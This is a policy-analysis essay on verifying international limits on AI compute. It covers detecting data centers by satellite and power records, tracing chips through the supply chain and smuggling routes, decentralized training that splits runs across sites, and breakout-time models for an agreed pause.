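A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on a roof or concrete pad that also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 doesn't need chillers either. The whole installation fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Aerial photographs show finer detail than satellite images, but that doesn't help if the building has no distinguishing feature.

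Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. A data center uses a lot of power steadily, day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But other customers also have steady loads, and there are more of them at smaller loads. Koopmanschap and Barten take their data center counts from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that probably undercounts Chinese sites.

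| H100-equivalents | Continuous load | Data centers worldwide with at least that load | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

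Power data is still valuable alongside satellite images because the two kinds of evidence are independent. A building that looks ordinary in images may use an unusually large amount of electricity. But the records belong to the utility, and a utility in a rival country is unlikely to share them, so a foreign government would probably have to obtain them through espionage.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and that detection becomes much harder below that. Their empirical evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below 10 MW (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

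Four misses are weak evidence for a floor at exactly 10 MW. The largest missed site had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the test does not show whether the classifier can find sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. A perfect detection rate also does not rule out false alarms, since a program that flagged every large building would find every large data center. A government searching a whole country would need to know how many factories the classifier wrongly flags. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open study, which shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find.

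The case for a detection floor at 10 MW depends heavily on visible cooling, but the New Carlisle campus has about a hundred times that IT power and no visible cooling. News reports and filings made that site easy to identify, but they might not exist for a government project elsewhere. The 10 MW figure is therefore better understood as the size at which a typical data center becomes recognizable, and outsiders could still miss some larger ones.

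The floor also depends more on power than on compute, so as chips improve, a site can hold more H100-equivalents and stay below it. At the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW of IT power would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Even 10,000 H100s matter for some of the proposed limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^26 in just under four months.

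Deliberate concealment raises the minimum size at which a site can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range they regard as very uncertain, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may well do better than open research because they can combine satellite images with informants and other secret sources, but the public cannot check how much better. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory onward because they expect hidden data centers to be hard to find.

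### What the exterior doesn't show

Satellite images can't show what is inside the racks, so Epoch AI estimates the chips at Horinger by multiplying the number the buildings could hold by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. If every rack were full, the buildings would contain about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Heat or moving fans would show whether a hall was completely empty, but probably not whether three-quarters of the racks were in use or all of them.

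Cooling can help indicate what kind of computing a site does. Epoch AI leaves out the northern zone at Horinger because its cooling is too weak for AI work. But strong cooling doesn't prove that a site is for AI, since the bitcoin mine at Rockdale has it too. Even at a known AI site, the exterior doesn't reliably show what the chips are running, and distinguishing training from inference is harder still. Intercepted communications may not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive data traffic of a training run passes between machines inside the site, and the traffic that leaves it is modest and intermittent.

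It is often unclear who is using a data center and what they are using it for. AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies under agreements that are frequently secret, and Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center or how much of it they use, even when the rest of its analysis is sound. It lists Google DeepMind as only a speculative user of the Omaha site, although Google owns both. A government that saw Horinger's fans turning would know that Huawei was operating a large data center, but it could not tell from the images whether the chips were working on one military project or serving a thousand commercial customers.

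## Counting chips through the supply chain

A government can try to account for all advanced AI chips instead of searching for buildings. This is feasible because few companies can make these chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. That memory, a fast stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

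Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale. They also think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), so even an open competitor would need time. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) therefore considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold.

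### From the factory to the rack

Different companies hold the records for each stage of a chip's production. ASML knows who bought its machines. TSMC knows how many wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints chips, each designer ordered. The memory makers know how much memory they delivered, which can be used to check TSMC's numbers because each chip model needs a known amount. Outsiders can estimate these quantities too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use.

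After packaging and testing, a designer such as Nvidia often sells the chips to a server assembler, not to the company that will run them. Nvidia counts the revenue at that point, so its accounts don't show where the chips will end up. The assembler records serial numbers, obtains export permits and may have the buyer promise not to resell. Customs officers record the servers at each border. The data center's operator keeps the last record, an inventory of what it has installed.

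The records become less reliable after the assembler. In November 2026 the Taiwanese assembler Gigabyte confirmed that it had built a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data center. The serial numbers revealed part of the route, but only after the rack was found. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), they led to an unnamed Malaysian customer, who had received the rack legally in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the required permits and a signed agreement against diversion.

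Inventories can expose a gap sooner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) says that Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. It also mentions reports that the US government hid trackers in some AI chip shipments.

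Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would close these gaps. It would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility and halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. They think the system would work with today's supply chain, but they leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, and it would need an agreement that doesn't exist.

### Twenty million chips and an untraced remainder

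Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

These numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents. It also estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, so a count of China's physical chips would exceed 1.12 million from that model alone. Because an H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's processing speed, those chips add only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

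The 20.2 million total appears to describe the stock around the end of 2025 and is already out of date. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the stock grew at the same rate, it would have reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter.

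Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A separate estimate based on customs records shows that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself.

The number of untraced chips roughly limits how much compute somebody could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million with no known owner. A secret cluster could then be no larger than that, provided every chip with a known owner is where it should be.

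A million H100-equivalents is about the size of OpenAI's whole Stargate site in Abilene. A hidden cluster could be that large only if one owner held nearly every missing chip and put them all in one place. The building would then probably be visible in satellite images. The largest hidden cluster is therefore likely to be far smaller than the limit.

The limit could also be too low, because a known owner can still hide chips. Epoch AI's count of chips by owner does not show who uses them or where they are. A company could put some at an undisclosed site or lend them to its government without changing the count. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located data centers holding only 15 percent of the chips. Its more recent estimate is 45 percent, so most of the world's AI compute still has no confirmed location.

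Bookkeeping errors can also be as large as the limit. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations:

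- **Diversion from legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts these claims for error and then scales them up for cases that nobody detected, which gives a median of 530,000.
- **Resale inside China.** Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the estimated sales of each, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the gray market. This gives a median of 700,000.

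The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent because both draw on some of the same cases and news reports. The diversion figure also depends heavily on a guess about how much diverted compute investigators have detected. Epoch AI thinks the share is about 25 percent but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At the top of the overall range, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

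Trade statistics provide some independent support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China's customs service published figures showing $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) also used Chinese government records, along with trade and corporate data, to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

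More recent allegations are larger. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, but Reuters could not verify this. Adding all these chips to Epoch AI's total could count some twice, because the total already includes an estimate for Megaspeed.

Enforcement seems to help. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have continued through other routes or under false labels. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers that a shipper had declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026).

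### Rented chips and Chinese-made chips

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad without importing any. Those chips appear under the cloud company in ownership records and under the host country, such as Malaysia or Norway, in customs records. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with the model.

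Remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A US rule issued in November 2026 may reduce those shares. It requires an export license for chips going to any data center that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that data centers must check who ultimately owns their customers. If companies comply, the US government will have a record of the larger rentals, though a buyer could still split its demand into smaller ones.

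Foreign suppliers' records don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's total output of AI compute to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

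Analysts can also use foreign memory makers' past sales to help estimate how many chips Huawei can finish. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, while the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The sales data will become less useful as Chinese factories make more memory. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards for AI work in 2026, but Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis.

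ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute in total, including rented chips abroad, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these were bought legally and about 450,000 were smuggled, which leaves roughly 1.9 million from domestic production and rentals combined. A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on how much compute Chinese models need, gave nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

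The uncertainty is smallest for the chips that China bought openly. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought 395,000 to 570,000 chips, so its high estimate is about 1.4 times its low one. Epoch AI's high estimate for smuggled chips is 5.5 times its low one. Export controls limit how much compute China can get, but they also push its companies toward sources that foreigners struggle to count. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule from January could allow exports of up to a million chips. Those exports would greatly enlarge China's stock, but they would be easier to count because they would leave sales records.

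### Who can see the records

The United States has much better access to the supply chain. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are American companies subject to American regulators, and ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers are in friendly countries. But partner countries don't always enforce American rules. Singapore prosecutes fraud but says it does not enforce unilateral US export controls. Malaysia's trade minister had to publicly urge Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

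China can't demand these records, but it can learn a lot from public sources. Epoch AI built its ownership estimates from company disclosures, analyst reports and news coverage, nearly all of which China can read. The biggest American owners are listed companies that tell investors how much they spend. Much less public information is available about China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

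But public disclosures rarely show what a company's chips are doing, and the US government could ask companies to disclose less. China would then have to rely more on espionage. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times report that US officials believe Chinese intelligence recruited a woman close to Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, partly to gather information. The claim is unproven, but Nvidia's customer records would be an obvious target for a government that wanted to count American chips.

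China also faces a problem of scale, since a small percentage error in a large stock can hide a lot of compute. The Oracle mistake was about 5 percent of the world total but more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. A global count with an error that size could miss an American project that would require a large share of China's compute.

The two governments don't need identical tools, because each has to check only the other's chips. China would benefit from good American monitoring if it made Washington less likely to sabotage a harmless Chinese project by mistake. But the United States would be less safe if China monitored American chips badly, because Chinese leaders who couldn't tell whether a million chips were missing might assume the worst and act on weak evidence.

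A trigger based on chip counts could serve both sides only if the United States helped China verify American numbers. It could, for example, share serial numbers and delivery records and let Chinese inspectors check a sample of them against the chips in the racks. Secret military sites would be the hardest to verify. Barnett notes that even a state that honestly tracks its own chips must convince its rivals that it has no significant untracked compute, and that governments may refuse to open military data centers. Without such access, Beijing would have to trust American companies' records and would have little reason to accept a common trigger.

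## One training run, one cluster or the whole national stock

Even with a perfect count of a rival's chips, a government would still have to decide what should trigger a response. It could choose a single training run, a single cluster or the national compute stock, meaning all the AI chips a state and its companies can direct, wherever the chips are. A training run is closest to the act strategists fear, but it is nearly invisible from outside. A cluster is much easier to see, but its owner can split it. Rearranging chips doesn't change the national stock, but the size of the stock is evidence of what a state could do, and observers can infer little from it about what the state plans to do.

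### A single run

Most published limits apply to single training runs and assume that inspectors will check compliance. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the larger permitted runs to use only training methods from an approved list.

Even inspectors would find a single run hard to check. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center might prove that it had not carried out a large run. It would keep a record of its chips' work, and verifiers would re-run a sample of that work in a data center both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a violation. They think it would be difficult to recognize training from power consumption alone, because a cheating government would try to disguise the training.

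The final run, which produces the released model, also takes up only a small part of a developer's computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final runs, based on each run's FLOP, the likely utilization and the hourly rent of a chip. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the last two both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo video models are excluded.

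Developers also use many of their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Based on press reports of Anthropic's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and research and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

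If OpenAI still spent a tenth of its R&D compute on final training runs in 2025, those runs used about 5 percent of its total compute. A company in that position could halt its experiments, stop serving customers and put up to twenty times as much compute into its next final run. It would not need to buy any chips, and its buildings would look the same from outside.

### A cluster that its owner can split

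Governments can watch clusters because a very large training run has traditionally needed a single, very large site. Thousands of chips update a shared model in lockstep, so they need very fast connections, and one failed chip can stall all the others. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, notes that Meta's run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

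The simplest way to spread a training run over several sites is to give each one a full copy of the model. Each site processes its share of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, a list with a small correction for every parameter. After every batch, the sites have to exchange their gradients, each as large as the model itself, and average them. They then apply the same correction to every copy and start on the next batch.

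An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for decentralized training of a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

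*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of project that try to overcome this obstacle: large companies that link their own data centers, and volunteers who pool their chips over the internet. It treats both as a challenge for regulators, who have found single large sites convenient to oversee. A company can lay faster cables between its sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times larger than xAI's Grok 4 run, on 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fiber would connect them. Every connection would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

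In that design, the sites take about five seconds to process each batch and less than a quarter of a second to exchange the results, so spreading out the run lengthens 100 days of training by at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Nobody has built anything on this scale, but Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because a distributed run is more complicated and has more points of failure.

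### Sending less between sites

Volunteers can't lay their own cables, so their projects reduce how much data sites must exchange. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its copy of the model alone for many batches and then sends only the total change. Epoch AI reports that sites can wait up to 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. DeepSeek-V3 would still need about ten years on the home connection, so developers also compress the changes. They round each number to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange.

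Splitting a training run across sites wastes some compute. Using eight sites instead of one has the same effect on the model as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

A newer version of DiLoCo also lets sites train without waiting for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers at Google divide the chips into groups that train at their own pace. A central program collects changes from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back an updated model. The researchers simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. With all the chips in one group, the system did useful work only 40 percent of the time, even though it could continue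 without the failed machines. With 16 groups, it did useful work 86 percent of the time. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one of them trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Sabotage that disables one building can stall a conventional training run, but a decoupled run would lose only that building's contribution and continue at the other sites.

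*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet that developers had reported by March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion text fragments. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave during the run. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model's parameters, rounded to two bits each. That works out to about 2 gigabytes per upload, compared with 288 uncompressed. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text, although Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

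Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. INTELLECT-1, one of the leading internet runs before it, took 6 × 10^22. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold per year, while compute for internet runs has grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, from a much smaller base. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this before 2030, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. It thinks slow connections are a lesser problem.

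A government already has the chips or can requisition them, so its rivals can take little reassurance from the small size of volunteer runs. It could also compress the data its machines exchange and send it over much faster cables than volunteers use.

### What splitting does to a cluster trigger

Suppose a government wanted to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days without putting more than 10,000 H100s at any site, roughly the size at which a typical data center becomes recognizable from outside. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, the run would take 33,000 chips, which would need four sites if splitting the run wasted no compute. Epoch AI's extrapolation of the losses from splitting raises this to about five sites. For 10^27 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 75 sites and 750,000 chips. These numbers are rough because the losses were measured in experiments with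 no more than eight sites.

A cluster-size trigger would therefore be easy to evade at 10^26 FLOP and much harder at 10^27. Hiding five medium-sized data centers seems feasible for a large country. Hiding 75 would take far more people and construction, and supply-chain records might reveal that 750,000 chips were missing. The trigger would still help spot a developer that wasn't trying to hide. But Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on large runs would give violators a reason to spread them across many sites, so today's preference for giant campuses is a poor guide to what a cheating state would do.

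A government could respond by counting linked sites as one cluster, but it would have to know which sites were exchanging updates. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, though he thinks competent adversaries might defeat this. Compression makes such transfers harder to spot, because a 2-gigabyte upload is unremarkable for a data center. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections physically. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to customers but would be too slow for exchanging gradients. This would require access to the building, which an outside observer doesn't have. Lowering the permitted cluster size requires no access, but the limit would soon fall below what satellites can detect.

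### The national stock and breakout time

A limit on the national stock removes the incentive to split clusters, because the total is the same however a state arranges its chips. The natural measure for such a limit is breakout time, which is how long a state would need to complete a forbidden project after diverting its existing chips to the project. One million H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization deliver about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, enough to complete 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. The table applies the same calculation to other quantities of chips. The last row assumes that 72 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were in the United States.

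| Chips diverted to one run | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A large cluster | 100,000 | 290 days |
| About the size of Stargate Abilene | 1 million | 29 days |
| All the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 17 days |
| All the compute China can use, as ChinaTalk estimates it | 2.8 million | 10 days |
| All the chips in the United States at the end of 2025 | 14.5 million | 2 days |

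No country could achieve the shortest of these times, because its chips are of many types and spread across many places, and a model's updates have to happen one after another. A developer with more chips can process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches help very little, so doubling the number of chips no longer halves the time.

The best-known breakout calculation comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. American officials had estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The negotiators chose limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock that would lengthen this to at least a year, so that inspectors would have time to notice a violation and governments time to act.

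A one-year breakout time for 10^27 FLOP would allow each country about 80,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone used more than 20 times that number at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's estimate for China is 35 times that number. With the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, the allowance would be about 80 chips. Both countries would have to give up nearly all their AI hardware or put it under inspection, whereas Iran kept thousands of centrifuges running.

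The nuclear comparison fails in other ways too. International inspectors have a standard figure for the material in one bomb, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but nobody knows how many FLOP a decisive AI system would take. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens AI chips to enriched uranium, because the amount of compute affects what a model can do much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. For breakout time, though, a chip is more like a centrifuge, because neither is used up in making the product. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, where others could weigh it. But the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte of storage, and Barnett thinks a state might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one. Iran would also have had to change how its centrifuges worked while inspectors watched, whereas a data center operator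 can switch from serving customers to training by loading different software.

The times in the table also leave out research. If a project spent the same share of its chip time on final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, a million H100-equivalents would need about ten months for the whole project, including 29 days for the final run. At MiniMax's share, the project would take about four months. Copying a rival's methods saves some research, but Epoch AI notes that even MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A state that wanted a fast breakout could do the experiments beforehand, in runs too small to break any rule, and the breakout itself would then take closer to 29 days.

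A short breakout time is still weak evidence of a plan to break out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together, including OpenAI, probably used less than half. Most AI compute was therefore probably used for something other than developing or serving frontier models, and companies have many commercial reasons to buy more chips. Under a stock trigger, all of these purchases would count as steps toward a bid for dominance.

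### Less warning as the stock grows

Breakout time shrinks as a country adds chips, even if it starts no forbidden project. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a training run that would take a country 290 days would take it about 113 days one year later.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model of what this growth would do to an agreed pause. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both promise to stop improving their AI while inspectors look for secret work, but both keep adding chips. Gan asks how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if it cheated. The follower's progress comes from two sources:

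monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, or learning from the leader. In the model, it closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month (δ = 0.106) and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. If the follower's own research advanced at a constant speed *a* and the initial gap were *G*, it would catch up after ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

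In the full model, the follower's research speeds up because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. He also assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause is no closer to the leader in capability than it was at the beginning, but it has 16 times as much compute and does its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. If inspectors took ten months to discover the cheating, the leader could respond in time if it had begun at the start of the pause, but not if it had begun a year later.

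Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to cooperate. In the main example, each values a mutual pause at 2.5, a secret advance that the rival fails to answer at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and the cheater gets only the value of the race. Cheating is therefore no better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping that chance constant requires more intensive, more expensive monitoring, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. With the costs Gan chose, spending reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, cooperation can no longer be sustained.

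All these dates are outputs of a scenario, and they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control. Small changes to the inputs move the result a long way:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable to month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, it never is.
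- If the leader needs two months to restart its program, the date moves forward to month 10.9. Doubling compute every three months has the same effect.
- A follower with as much compute as the leader, relying only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months at the start. At the main example's monitoring costs, cooperation with such a rival is never supportable.

Gan assumes faster growth in compute than Epoch AI's recent figure, which implies a doubling about every nine months, so the real decline might be slower. The model also counts being overtaken, even temporarily, as a strategic defeat. In the main scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the final level of capability first.

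The detection standard may be too lenient, however. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but about two in three secret projects would still succeed. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would want a much higher chance of detection. At the start of Gan's main example, limiting the chance of a successful secret advance to 10 percent would require inspections more than three times as intensive as either country would pay for.

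The catch-up time falls in the model only because both countries keep adding chips. If they also froze their stocks during the pause, it would stay constant. This is a strong argument for limiting the national stock, since a cap on runs or clusters would let each side keep adding chips that would speed up a breakout. A freeze would also be easier to monitor than a cap on all the chips a country already owns, since new chips are easier to track than old ones.

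## Commercial data centers and false alarms

Companies that sell AI services are buying most of the chips that shorten breakout times. A government that fears a rival state's AI project is meant to give that state overwhelming power has to distinguish the project from many ordinary data centers. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Including cooling and other overheads, their capacity was 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

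### How many sites a threshold would catch

The five largest sites at that time all belonged to American companies:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
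| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle during November. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The estimate then rose by 300 MW within a month, an increase three times the size of a 100 MW threshold.

Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle exceed 1 GW of IT power. Abilene would probably exceed it too if the threshold applied to total power, which is usually 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power. *Map & projects*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's figures, listed 28 sites above 100 MW in mid-2026. The number has almost certainly grown since, and Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

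Developers are planning more data centers above 100 MW. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, counted 377 public proposals for such sites from early 2021 to the end of 2025 in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), and its *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) added 84 from the first half of 2026. The institute expects developers to build about half of what they propose, which would mean roughly 230 sites, though some would have less power than planned. AI accounts for almost 60 percent of the power in the 2025 proposals, so a 100 MW threshold would also catch many data centers that have little to do with AI.

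A much lower threshold would cover most of the cloud industry. According to Computer Weekly's *Go West! US datacentres head for available and cheap energy*, the research firm Synergy counted 1,360 data centers run by the major cloud and data center operators at the end of 2025. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reports that Synergy is tracking another 915 that are planned or under construction.

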